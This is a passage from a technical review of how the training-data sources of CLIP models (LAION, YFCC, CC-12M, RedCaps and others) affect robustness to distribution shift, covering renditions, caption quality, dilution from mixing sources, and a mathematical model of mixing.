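An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) asked whether CLIP does well because its training data contains close matches to the test images. They found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% that have one in ImageNet's training set. CLIP classifies 69% of sketches correctly when LAION contains a duplicate, but only 35% when nothing in LAION is very similar.

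That correlation does not prove that the matches cause the accuracy, since common objects may be both easier to recognise and more likely to have a close match. The researchers therefore removed the matches and retrained. They measured the similarity s of two images as the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors. For each test image t, they found its nearest neighbour in ImageNet's training set and removed from LAION every image x with

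s(t, x) > max s(t, z), where z runs over ImageNet's training images.

After this step, no image in LAION is closer to a test image than that test image's nearest neighbour in ImageNet. The researchers also added ImageNet's training images to LAION so that the nearest neighbours would be equally close in both datasets.

For ImageNet-Sketch, the rule removed 8.3 million of 201 million images, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, it removed 5.7 million, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. The model pruned for ImageNet-Sketch scored 68.3% on ImageNet. The trend among ImageNet classifiers predicts only about 14% on sketches at that score, so the model kept about 30 points of effective robustness without the most similar images.

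The two results are compatible because the pruning left many renditions in the dataset. In the version pruned for six test sets at once, at least 6.4% of the images, or about 12 million, were still renditions, according to the 2024 paper. The rule removes a sketch of a dog that closely resembles one in the test set, but it leaves dissimilar sketches of dogs and sketches of most other things. Evidently, CLIP does much better when its training data includes plenty of renditions, even if none closely matches the test image.

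Neither experiment shows how closely those renditions must match the classes in the test set. The 2023 paper leaves open whether a model that has seen photographs of dogs and sketches of cats would recognise a sketch of a dog. If it would, a source needs only a varied supply of drawings. If not, the drawings must show the same classes as the test set, and a model trained on a source full of maps or portraits would gain little from them on ImageNet-Sketch.

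### Can a network tell the sources apart?

To count renditions, someone must first decide that renditions matter. Another approach is to train a network to guess which dataset an image came from, then find out what it relies on. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained such a network on a million images each from YFCC, CC-12M and DataComp (a collection of about a billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl). The network identified the right dataset for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, although they could browse the training images without a time limit. As a control, Liu and He split YFCC at random into three parts and trained a network to tell the parts apart. It did no better than chance on new images.

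In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) repeated the task with altered images to see which information the network needs. Their network reached 82.0% accuracy on the original images, 73.2% on object outlines alone, and 69.8% on maps that colour each region by its object class. A text network reached 63.8% using only one-sentence descriptions of the images written by another model. The average colour of each image alone gave 48.5%, partly because YFCC's pictures are darker.

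The differences in content reflect where the images come from. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and groups of people, and a wider variety of objects in each picture. CC-12M and DataComp have more logos, product pictures and other digital graphics, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the professionally made material on web pages. This fits with CC-12M being much more robust than YFCC on renditions, although graphics are a broader category than drawings of objects.

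A recent objection is that the network mostly detects image size. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that the datasets contain images with different original resolutions, and that resizing them to a common size leaves traces. They gave the trained networks meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. Shrinking every image to 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 70%.

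To measure content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou computed image vectors with DINOv2, a network trained without labels or captions. They then grouped the vectors into three clusters without giving the algorithm each image's source dataset. The best matching of clusters to datasets assigned 47.0% of images to the correct dataset, not far above the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that the differences in content are real but much smaller than earlier work suggested.

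The tests with artificial textures convincingly show that resolution inflates the classification scores. The clustering result is weaker evidence that the content is similar, because clustering separates images by their largest differences, and a beach differs more from a dog than a dog on Flickr does from a dog on Wikipedia. The datasets remain fairly easy to tell apart using the one-sentence descriptions, which avoid most of the resolution problem.

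A difference between datasets can affect robustness even when it doesn't separate them cleanly. In hand-labelled samples, 26.2% of LAION images and 1.6% of ImageNet images were renditions. A classifier that identified renditions perfectly and guessed LAION for those and ImageNet for the rest would be right only 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. Yet removing renditions from LAION cuts accuracy on rendition tests by about half.

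Datasets can also be easy to tell apart and still give similar robustness. Liu and He's network identified whether an image came from YFCC, CC-12M or LAION with 85.0% accuracy. If it could not distinguish CC-12M from LAION, it could score at most 67%. But these two sources have similar effective robustness on all four shifts, so the differences between them, whether in resolution or subject matter, seem to have little effect on these tests.

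A more informative comparison is to train a model on one dataset and test it on another. Liu and He did this with MoCo v3, a contrastive method that matches altered copies of the same image and uses no captions. The table gives the loss on new images for four of their datasets (lower is better).

| Trained on | YFCC | WIT | CC-12M | LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.20 | 2.76 |
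| WIT | 1.97 | 1.74 | 2.06 | 2.29 |
| CC-12M | 1.97 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 1.87 |
| LAION | 2.33 | 2.24 | 1.90 | 1.78 |

Every model does best on the dataset it was trained on. Models trained on CC-12M or LAION also do well on the other of the two, while models trained on YFCC or WIT do worst on LAION. CLIP's results on ImageNet-R divide the sources the same way, with CC-12M and LAION ahead of YFCC and WIT. This suggests that the images alone are enough to produce the grouping, but the comparison is indirect, because Liu and He did not measure robustness and used different versions of the datasets than Nguyen and colleagues did.

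### Caption quality

The text differs between sources at least as visibly as the pictures do. Flickr users seldom describe what their photographs visibly show. OpenAI's filter also left some useless text in YFCC. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) notes that the filter accepted a photograph if either its title or its description qualified. A photograph with a usable description can therefore keep a file name as its title.

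A common measure of caption quality is the CLIP score, the similarity that a trained CLIP model assigns to an image and its caption. With one of OpenAI's models, the average is 0.314 for Shutterstock, 0.306 for CC-12M, 0.281 for RedCaps and 0.262 for YFCC. LAION's average must also be above 0.3, because its makers removed pairs that scored below that. The three sources that do well on ImageNet-R therefore have the highest average scores, so better captions may explain their performance.

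CLIP score depends on the picture as well as the text. A drawing of a single object on a white background is probably easier to match with a short caption than a crowded snapshot, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that filtering by CLIP score favours certain kinds of images, such as those containing text. The pictures that make a source robust can therefore also raise its average score. The average also predicts accuracy poorly. Trained on about 15 million pairs from a single source, CLIP reaches 21.0% on ImageNet with Shutterstock and 22.6% with YFCC, although YFCC's average score is much lower.

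*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) separates the effect of captions from that of images. The researchers trained CLIP twice on the same 100,000 YFCC images, once with the original titles and once with captions written by BLIP, a captioning model. They then froze the image encoder, trained a simple classifier on its vectors for each of 12 other tasks, and averaged the accuracies. The BLIP captions raised the average from 34.7% to 54.8%. On 100,000 images from an earlier, smaller version of Conceptual Captions, where the original text was already more descriptive, they raised it only from 53.1% to 53.7%.

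With the original captions, CLIP did worse on both datasets than the image-only method SimCLR, which averaged 55.5% on YFCC and 55.9% on Conceptual Captions. Captions can therefore make a model worse when the dataset is small. Santurkar and colleagues found that captions began to help at about 200,000 images for Conceptual Captions and 500,000 for YFCC.

Consistent wording matters too. The researchers generated captions from the object labels of COCO, a dataset of about 120,000 images with careful human descriptions. When the captions named every object and always used the same word for each, the average was 59.2%. It dropped to 56.6% when the captions left out some objects and switched between synonyms. With the human descriptions, it was 57.5%.

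These effects are large, but they probably don't account for the differences between the six sources. The advantage of machine-written captions shrank from 20 points to 3 (61.8% against 58.8%) with 500,000 YFCC images, and the six-source experiment used at least 5 million pairs per source. Santurkar and colleagues also measured how well the image vectors transfer to new tasks, and didn't fit a trend between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on its shifts. Better captions might raise both accuracies and move a model along its line, leaving its effective robustness unchanged. That would help explain how LAION and CC-12M can share a line while accuracy rises at different rates as pairs are added.

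### Robust classifiers without a language objective

In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tested whether robustness requires captions or CLIP's loss function. If it does, ordinary classifiers trained on similar images should do much worse on the shifted test sets. The researchers used JANuS, a collection of images from 100 ImageNet classes that have both labels and captions. The images come from ImageNet, LAION, YFCC and OpenImages, another public dataset. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on these images, either with CLIP's loss on the captions or with cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting a class label.

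The two losses gave very similar accuracy on small training sets, but on larger ones the cross-entropy models were more accurate on the shifted test sets. A cross-entropy classifier trained on 2.4 million images roughly matched OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, both on the 100 classes and on their shifted versions.

The comparison of dataset sizes favors the classifier, which had 24,000 training images for each class it had to recognize, while OpenAI's model was trained on the wide range of subjects people post on the web. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much data a general-purpose model needs. It does show that a network can do well on sketches and other shifts without learning from captions, provided the training images are suitable.

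Feuer and colleagues' measure also limits what can be concluded about the sources. They report average accuracy on four shifts, so their cross-entropy models may be better classifiers without lying on a higher line. They chose it because they trained on many different datasets, and Nguyen and colleagues had shown that the linear trend depends on the training data. Feuer and colleagues' result, together with the experiment in which Fang and colleagues replaced CLIP's text encoder with a plain text search, makes the images the more likely cause of the differences between sources. No one has tested this directly by exchanging captions between two of the six sources and fitting the lines again.

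### Matching results to explanations

Of the explanations for the single-source results, only the one for LAION's lead on renditions rests on a controlled removal of content:

| Single-source result | Candidate explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LAION does well on renditions | It contains many renditions | Tested: the advantage shrinks sharply without them |
| Shutterstock leads on sketches | It sells illustrations and vector graphics | Partly tested: photographs alone do worse on an average of several shifts |
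| CC-12M is about as robust as LAION | Web pages contain many graphics | Conjecture supported by descriptions of the images |
| YFCC does poorly on renditions | Flickr users mostly upload their own photographs | Conjecture supported by descriptions of the images |
| WIT does poorly on renditions | Wikipedia's drawings may show the wrong subjects | Conjecture |
| RedCaps leads on ObjectNet | Reddit users photograph objects at home | Conjecture |
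| All six sources share a line on ImageNet-V2 | The test repeats ImageNet's own collection process, so no source has a special supply of similar images | Conjecture, though removing renditions from LAION left this line in place |
| LAION and CC-12M gain accuracy at different rates | Their captions differ in quality | Conjecture: the caption experiments measured transfer on other datasets |

A simple count of renditions does not easily explain the results for Wikipedia, whose articles include many paintings, diagrams and maps. These images may rarely show the animals and everyday objects in ImageNet's classes, but that would explain the results only if CLIP needs to see drawings of those subjects. The experiments on LAION leave that question open.

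The explanation for RedCaps is plausible because ObjectNet's photographs also show ordinary objects in people's homes. Renditions are an unlikely alternative explanation because removing them from LAION barely changed effective robustness on ObjectNet. One could test this directly by removing photographs taken at home from RedCaps and retraining CLIP on the rest. This would require a classifier that recognises such photographs, which are probably harder to define than drawings.

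## Training runs on mixtures of sources

Shutterstock produces the most robust models on sketches, and RedCaps does so on photographs of household objects. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a model trained on several sources would inherit the strengths of each. They used input mixing, which means training one model on image-text pairs drawn at random from several sources. Where the sources differed in robustness, the model trained on the mixture had lower effective robustness than a model trained on the best source alone, an effect known as dilution.

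### YFCC and LAION in equal parts

Nguyen and colleagues first mixed 7.5 million pairs from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION. They compared this mixture with 15 million pairs from each source alone, training several models on each set to trace a line. The mixture's line fell between the other two. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are the most informative tests here, because Shi and colleagues separately found that LAION's effective robustness was about 13 points higher than YFCC's on both. The two sources share a line on ImageNet-V2, so that test can't show whether the mixture falls between them.

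Keeping the total at 15 million pairs removes dataset size as an explanation. If the mixture had been twice as large as each source, any difference might have come from the extra pairs, or from the extra updates a model gets when it makes the same number of passes through a larger set. The fixed size also reflects a practical limit. LAION's later collection of 5 billion pairs is a subset of about 50 billion images from Common Crawl, more than anyone could train on in a reasonable time when Nguyen and colleagues wrote. When a dataset builder can't use every available pair, each pair from Flickr replaces one from another source.

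Because of the fixed budget, the mixed model is trained on only half as many LAION pairs as the LAION model, so its lower robustness might come from the missing LAION data rather than the added Flickr photographs. To check, Nguyen and colleagues trained on all their data from both sources, about 30 million pairs, and got nearly the same line as with the smaller mixture. Adding Flickr photographs therefore lowered effective robustness even when no LAION data was removed.

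The agreement between the two mixtures fits the subsampling experiments of Miller and colleagues, in which models trained on random subsets stayed on the same line as models trained on the full dataset. The half-and-half mixture of 15 million pairs is in effect a random half of the 30-million-pair mixture. So a mixture behaves like a single source, and its line depends much more on the proportions of its sources than on its size. The larger mixture presumably gives more accurate models, further up the same line, but Nguyen and colleagues do not tabulate the difference.

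They then kept the total at 15 million pairs and varied the ratio, from YFCC alone to LAION alone. The line moved gradually from YFCC's position to LAION's. No ratio gave a line above LAION's, so adding Flickr photographs to LAION never improved robustness. The gradual change suggests that a small share of a weaker source does little harm, though the exact amount is hard to read from the plots. The change may not be proportional, so a mixture with one fifth of its pairs from YFCC may lose more or less than one fifth of the gap between the two lines.

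### Other combinations

Mixing YFCC with LAION might be a special case, since LAION contains many drawings and YFCC probably contains few. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also mixed YFCC with RedCaps. Both consist largely of photographs that people posted themselves, and RedCaps has its advantage on ObjectNet, a test set of photographs. At every ratio tried, the mixture's line again fell between those of the two sources, so dilution evidently does not require a source with many drawings.

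The largest combination took 2.7 million pairs from each of the six sources, 16.2 million in total. On each shift, its line fell below that of the best single source. Shutterstock, the best source on sketches, and RedCaps, the best on ObjectNet, each supplied only a sixth of the pairs.

CLIP's training method may also explain the dilution. The model learns to pick out an image's true caption from the other captions in the batch, and in a mixed batch many of the other captions come from a different source than the image. A network might use style alone to reject a Reddit post's title as the caption of a stock photograph, without learning much about the picture. If these easy comparisons caused the dilution, ordinary classifiers, which train without them, should not show it.

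Nguyen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, two sets of small images with the same ten classes. CINIC-10 combines images from CIFAR-10 with shrunken images from ImageNet. They used three networks of increasing depth (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50), always with 50,000 training images, and varied the number of epochs to get models of different accuracies. They then plotted each model's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set against its accuracy on the CINIC-10 test set. Models trained on a mixture of the two datasets fell on lines between those of models trained on each dataset alone.

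This makes it unlikely that the effect requires captions or the contrastive loss, though they may still add to it in CLIP. The two datasets overlap, since CINIC-10 is itself a mixture that includes CIFAR-10 images. Each test set in the plot also comes from one of the two datasets, so a model trained on CIFAR-10 does unusually well on CIFAR-10 for its accuracy on CINIC-10, and the reverse holds for a model trained on CINIC-10. A model trained on both should fall between these two, which does not make it a worse classifier.

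### The exact claim of dilution

Take one shifted test set and two sources, A and B. Let f_A(x) be the shifted accuracy, on the probit scale, that A's linear trend predicts for a model with ImageNet accuracy x, and define f_B(x) and f_M(x) in the same way for B and for the mixture. Dilution then means that

min(f_A(x), f_B(x)) ≤ f_M(x) ≤ max(f_A(x), f_B(x))

over the range of accuracies that the experiment covers. For the six-source mixture, Nguyen and colleagues report only that its line lies below the best source's. All of this is an empirical finding about CLIP, although they also prove an intermediate slope for a much simpler kind of classifier.

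The inequality compares models with the same ImageNet accuracy, so it does not imply that mixing lowers accuracy. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a source's line lies 0.2 below the diagonal on the probit scale and a mixture's line lies 0.4 below the diagonal. A model trained on the source alone reaches 30% on ImageNet and 23.4% on the shifted set. A model trained on the mixture, which is larger, reaches 38% on ImageNet and 24.0% on the shifted set. The second model is more accurate on both tests but less robust, because a model on the source's line with 38% on ImageNet would score 30.7% on the shifted set.

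Dilution also applies to each shift separately, so a mixture that falls between its two sources on every shift can still have a higher average than either. Suppose source A gives 12 points of effective robustness on sketches and 2 on ObjectNet, an average of 7, while source B gives 2 and 8, an average of 5. A mixture halfway between them on both tests would have 7 and 5 points, an average of 6, which is worse than A. But a mixture with 10 points on sketches and 6 on ObjectNet, which also lies between its sources on both tests, would average 8.

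If a mixture's score falls the same fraction of the way from source A's score to source B's on every test, its average is a weighted mean of the two sources' averages and cannot exceed the higher one. To exceed it, the mixture must score closer to whichever source is stronger on at least some tests, so that a minority of suitable images improves the score by more than its share of the training data.

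This matters for the six-source result, which compares the mixture with a different single-source model on each test. No model in the experiment has both Shutterstock's line on sketches and RedCaps' line on ObjectNet, so no one could choose such a model over the mixture. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that sampling randomly from all candidate sources for the sake of diversity does not give a better dataset. Their evidence supports this for someone building a dataset with one known shift in mind. To show that it also holds for someone who cares about several shifts, they would have to compare averages, which they do not report.

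They also advise testing each source separately and then taking more pairs from the better ones. This follows from the ratio experiment, again provided that the builder knows which shifts matter. All of the mixtures drew pairs at random from whole sources. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that selecting individual images or subsets with complementary strengths might avoid dilution, but they did not test this.

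### Mixing photographs and renditions from one source

Each of the six web sources already contains several styles of image, so mixing two of them changes many proportions at once. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the experiment, using the classifiers they had built to sort LAION. They made LAION-Natural from 57 million natural images and LAION-Rendition from the 16 million images that their strict classifier labeled as renditions, then combined the two in chosen proportions to make LAION-Mix. Both datasets were collected in the same way and went through the same CLIP-score filter. The image encoder was a transformer rather than the ResNet-50 that Nguyen and colleagues used, so the experiment also tests whether the pattern depends on the network.

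On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, effective robustness depended on the composition of the training set. Models trained only on renditions lay much further from the line of ImageNet classifiers than models trained only on natural images, and models trained on mixtures of the two fell in between.

A mixture with 13 million renditions among 57 million images (about 23%) came closest to the effective robustness of models trained on ordinary LAION data. This share is nearer to the 26.2% that the annotator found by hand than to the 13.9% from the classifiers' default setting, perhaps because some images that the classifiers label ambiguous have some of the same effect in training as renditions.

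Accuracy responded differently. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets when renditions replace some of the natural images and the total stays at 57 million:

| Renditions in the training set | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million | 38.6 | 42.1 |

Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions lowers scores on natural tests by less than one point and raises scores on renditions by 23 points. Replacing 3 million more lowers the natural scores by another 0.4 points and raises the rendition scores by only 1.3. This disproportionate interpolation lets a mixture do well on average, because a minority of renditions greatly improves the rendition scores while the loss of the natural images they displace has little effect on the natural scores.

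Mayilvahanan and colleagues looked for the best ratio of natural images to renditions by training models on datasets of several sizes and plotting each model's average accuracy on natural tests against its average accuracy on renditions. They treated the model furthest from the origin as the best overall. At every dataset size, that model had been trained on a mixture with between one and three natural images for each rendition. If anything, distance from the origin favours models that do much better on one kind of test over balanced models with the same average accuracy, so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain why mixtures did best.

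The optimum depends on weighting the two groups of tests equally. Someone who expects to classify only photographs would want fewer renditions. The supply of 16 million renditions also limits the search, because an equal mixture cannot exceed 32 million images. LAION as collected has roughly two to four natural images per rendition, depending on how they are counted, so it falls inside this range or slightly outside it.

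A further experiment added renditions to a fixed number of natural images. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on rendition tests. The network seems to learn something from natural images about what objects look like that carries over to renditions, so a modest number of renditions is then enough. An extra rendition still helped on rendition tests much more than an extra natural image did. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on natural images, but the gains soon diminished.

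Adding photographs to a fixed set of drawings lowers the share of drawings, so the interpolation result predicts lower effective robustness on sketches. Accuracy on sketches still rises, because the model learns more about the objects. But accuracy on natural images rises more, and effective robustness measures only sketch accuracy relative to natural-image accuracy.

The source with the highest effective robustness can be a poor training set. A model trained only on drawings may do very well on sketches relative to its ImageNet accuracy simply because that accuracy is low. The Shutterstock model trained only on vector graphics showed this pattern. Adding photographs to such a source would probably lower the model's effective robustness but improve its accuracy on nearly everything.

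### Training on many styles

The mixtures above usually included some images in the style of the test. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) asked how training on a mixture of styles affects CLIP's performance on a style missing from that mixture. They also asked whether the drawings in the training set must show the same classes as the test, a question the experiments on LAION had left open.

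The researchers began with natural images from ImageNet-Captions and the photographic part of DomainNet, then added various combinations of DomainNet's clip art, infographics, paintings, doodles and sketches. They chose 15 of DomainNet's 345 classes for testing, including banana, lion, pizza and tractor, and always tested on images of these classes in one chosen style. In every run, the training data included the test classes as natural images and in any added styles other than the test style. The runs differed in whether the training data included the test style and, if so, whether it included the 15 test classes in that style.

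DomainNet has no captions, so Kempf and colleagues made them from templates such as "a sketch of a lion" or "an image of a lion". For each test style, they kept the mixtures at comparable sizes by dropping images at random while preserving the proportions between styles. The set with only natural images was slightly smaller. All the models in the table use a ResNet-50, and the accuracies are averages over three training runs:

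| Training data | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Natural and other styles, without the test style | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Natural and test style, without the test classes in that style | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Natural, other styles and test style, without the test classes in that style | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
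| Natural and test style, all classes | 37.2 | 21.5 | 45.5 | 56.0 | 50.3 |
| Natural, other styles and test style, all classes | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Diversity clearly helps with unseen sketches and clip art. A model that has never seen a DomainNet sketch gains almost 11 points on sketches from training on the other styles, and one that has never seen DomainNet clip art gains 7 points on clip art. Mixtures with many styles also had higher effective robustness on these two tests. But infographics gain less than two points, and paintings show no gain, perhaps because they keep much of the detail of photographs.

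To find out which styles were responsible, Kempf and colleagues added them one at a time. Adding clip art or paintings improved accuracy on sketches the most, while infographics and doodles helped little or slightly reduced it. Adding sketches improved accuracy on clip art the most. The benefit therefore depends more on whether the mixture includes styles that resemble the test style than on how many styles it includes.

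### Why diversity helps while dilution still occurs

The results on sketches show both effects. Adding the four other styles to natural images raises accuracy from 19.5% to 30.1%, but adding them to a training set that already has sketches of every class lowers it from 50.3% to 44.3%. The total size stays about the same, so the new images replace others. When the set has no sketches, they replace photographs, and some of the new images resemble sketches more than photographs do. When the set has sketches, the new images replace some of those too, and clip art is less useful than sketches for training a model that will be tested on sketches.

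The other four test styles show the same kind of loss when the training set already covers them, though the loss for clip art is only 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs. These losses are in accuracy, so they are a stronger warning than diluted robustness alone would be. But they come from an extreme case, in which one part of the training data matches the test exactly. Web sources match any given test only loosely, and someone building a training set without knowing the test cannot tell which source would match it best.

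Claims that diversity helps and claims that mixing dilutes robustness rest on different comparisons. Kempf and colleagues compare a mixture with natural images alone, which are the weakest preparation for sketches, while Nguyen and colleagues compare a mixture with the strongest source available. A mixture can beat natural images alone and still lose to the strongest source. Kempf and colleagues did not train on clip art alone, so their experiment cannot show whether a broad mixture would beat its most sketch-like source on a style that none of its sources contains.

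### Right style, wrong subjects

Adding sketches of 330 other classes to a training set of natural images did not improve accuracy on sketches of the 15 test classes, which was 19.2%. When the training set also included the other styles, adding these sketches lowered accuracy slightly, from 30.1% to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had taken a shortcut by learning that a sketch always shows one of the 330 classes, which were among the possible answers in the test.

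They checked this by replacing these sketches with ones from ImageNet-Sketch, using only classes that do not occur in DomainNet. None of the classes the model had seen sketched was now a possible answer, so it could no longer mistake a sketched lion for one of them. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% with natural images and from 28.1% to 36.9% with the full range of styles. A mixture with sketches of the test classes reached 44.3%. So a model can learn to recognise sketches of one set of objects partly from sketches of another, if it has seen the first set in other styles.

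Drawings of other objects can evidently improve robustness a good deal, which somewhat weakens the conjecture that Wikipedia's drawings do little for robustness because they show the wrong subjects. A weaker version is still plausible, since ImageNet-Sketch shows single animals and objects while Wikipedia's drawings include maps and diagrams. The result may also help explain why CLIP kept most of its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch after researchers removed LAION's closest matches to the test images. Kempf and colleagues propose that the model made up for the removed images by combining familiar objects with a familiar style, though they did not test this on LAION.

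Transfer almost completely failed for doodles. In the mixture of all styles, the model recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen doodled, but only 1.7% from the 15 test classes, which it had seen as photographs, paintings and sketches but not as doodles. When all the captions left out the style, the figures fell to 46.2% and 0.7%.

Kempf and colleagues then identified, for each class and style, the neurons that contributed most to the prediction and the connections between them. Doodles shared fewer of these neurons with other styles, and their connections were less similar, with a similarity score of 0.218 against 0.268 for the other styles. A network can apparently learn part of a mixture using partly separate neurons and connections. The strengths gained from one source then stay confined to images like those in that source, which may be one reason why training on two sources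 does not combine their advantages. The analysis covers only one unusual style and does not show that the same happens with Flickr and Common Crawl.

### From controlled mixtures to web sources

Web sources, unlike the datasets combined in these experiments, are already mixtures. Kempf and colleagues repeated their tests with CC-12M in place of ImageNet-Captions as the base, and the benefit of adding styles shrank. Adding the four other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 48.3% to 51.2% with CC-12M, compared with 19.6% to 31.8% in a comparable run with ImageNet-Captions. The DomainNet images formed a smaller part of the larger dataset, and CC-12M already contained many sketches and clip-art images.

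Even at this size, a badly chosen addition could reduce accuracy. When the researchers added only sketches of the 330 other classes to CC-12M, accuracy on sketches of the test classes fell from 48.3% to 41.7%. The added images matched the test images in style but not in class, so someone who chose data by style alone would have expected accuracy to improve.

The pattern held for other networks and for another contrastive loss, though the size of the gain varied. With a small transformer as image encoder, training on the other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 5.9% to 8.2%. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same images also became more robust as the range of styles grew, so the effect of mixing styles does not depend on language. CLIP remained ahead of them throughout, which Kempf and colleagues attribute to its richer captions. Fang and colleagues found a smaller role for language.

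These experiments vary style, but web sources also differ in other ways. RedCaps leads on ObjectNet, which is difficult because of its viewpoints and backgrounds, and nobody has built an equivalent of LAION-Mix for those. It is established that a small share of renditions in the training data brings a disproportionate benefit, but it is still a guess that the same holds for the household photographs that may give RedCaps its advantage.

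## A mathematical model of mixing and filtering

When CLIP is trained on a mixture of sources, its line falls between the lines of those sources. Nguyen and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a model with two classes, a linear classifier and no text, so it can arise without a deep network or captions of uneven quality. They proved three theorems, which derive the linear trend, show that a mixture has an intermediate slope, and show that filtering data with a more robust model raises the slope. Because the model separates a line's slope from a classifier's position on the line, it can also show when mixing improves accuracy.

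### Sources as directions

In the model, an image is a list of d numbers, x, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each source has a mean vector θ. Images of class +1 scatter around θ, and images of class −1 scatter around −θ:

x = yθ + (‖θ‖/ρ) z

Here ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, and z is noise with d independent entries, each with mean zero and variance one. The larger ρ is, the more clearly the signal stands out from the noise. Nguyen and colleagues call ρ² the signal-to-noise ratio. (This ρ has nothing to do with effective robustness, for which Taori and colleagues use the same letter.)

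Multiplying each image by its own label flips class −1 onto class +1, so all the products yx scatter around θ. The simplest way to train a classifier is to average them over n examples:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

The classifier answers +1 for a new image x if the inner product ⟨x, θ̂⟩ is positive, and −1 otherwise. Averaging divides the noise in each coordinate by √n, so

θ̂ = θ + (ξ‖θ‖/(ρ√n)) z

with ξ = 1. Other values of ξ stand for training methods that are more or less noisy than plain averaging.

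The test sets follow the same model, with mean θ₁ and clarity ρ₁ for the reference test set and θ₂ and ρ₂ for the shifted one. The cosine of the angle between θ and θ₁ measures how closely a source resembles the reference test set, and is 0 when the two are unrelated.

### Why sample size cancels out

Take a classifier θ̂ that has finished training, and an image from the reference test. The classifier is right when y⟨x, θ̂⟩ is positive. This score has the mean ‖θ₁‖ ‖θ̂‖ cos(θ₁, θ̂) and the standard deviation ‖θ₁‖ ‖θ̂‖/ρ₁. It is a sum of many small independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem it approximately follows a normal distribution. Its chance of being positive depends only on the mean divided by the standard deviation, in which the lengths cancel:

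accuracy on the reference test = Φ(ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ̂))

The probit scale undoes Φ, so the trends are linear on that scale. For example, if ρ₁ is 2 and the cosine is 0.5, the classifier's accuracy is 1 on the probit scale, or about 84%.

With less training data, θ̂ contains more noise. In a space with many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. The noise therefore makes θ̂ longer without tilting it towards θ₁ or θ₂, and both cosines shrink by the same factor:

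cos(θ₁, θ̂) ≈ cos(θ₁, θ) / √(1 + ξ²d/(ρ²n))

and likewise for θ₂. When one divides the probit accuracy on the shifted test by that on the reference test, the square root drops out, and with it the sample size n and the training method ξ:

slope = cos(θ₂, θ) ρ₂ / (cos(θ₁, θ) ρ₁)

By Theorem 1, collecting more data from the same source moves a classifier up a line whose slope depends only on the source and the two tests. The line always passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%, because a classifier made of pure noise guesses at random on both tests. The theorem also bounds the deviation from the line, which goes to zero as n and d grow in proportion.

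Miller and colleagues had earlier derived a linear trend from a similar model. Their shifted test rescales the mean and noise of the original test and moves the mean in a random direction. Any linear classifier whose training is independent of that direction falls close to a line whose slope depends only on the two rescaling factors. This explains why so many different classifiers share a line, but it also implies that every source has the same line. Miller and colleagues noted that pretraining data containing information about the shift could lift a model above the line. In the model of Nguyen and colleagues, a source contains such information when its θ points partly along θ₂, which makes its line steeper.

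### The published accuracy formula

The accuracy formula published by Nguyen and colleagues has ρ√n/(ξ√d) in place of the factor 1/√(1 + ξ²d/(ρ²n)). The two agree when training noise dominates but diverge as the amount of data grows. The table compares them for a source with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 to the two tests, with ρ, ρ₁, ρ₂ and ξ all equal to 1.

| Training examples per dimension | Direct calculation: reference | Direct calculation: shifted | Published formula: reference | Published formula: shifted |
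|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 | 57.5 |
| 1 | 71.4 | 66.4 | 78.8 | 72.6 |
| 10 | 77.7 | 71.6 | 99.4 | 97.1 |

The last row of the published formula is impossible. With ρ₁ = 1 and normally distributed noise, the two classes overlap so much that even the best classifier, which points exactly along θ₁, has an accuracy of only Φ(1), or 84.1%.

The discrepancy seems to come from a dropped term in the proof. The score contains the test image's noise multiplied by the true mean θ, and the same noise multiplied by the training noise, but the published calculation keeps only the second product. Plentiful training data removes the training noise but not the noise in the test images. Nguyen's 2026 thesis reprints the formula unchanged.

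The slope is 0.75 in every row under both formulas, so the three theorems still hold after the correction. Statements about accuracy do not always hold after it, and mixing is one case where the choice of formula matters.

### Mixing two sources

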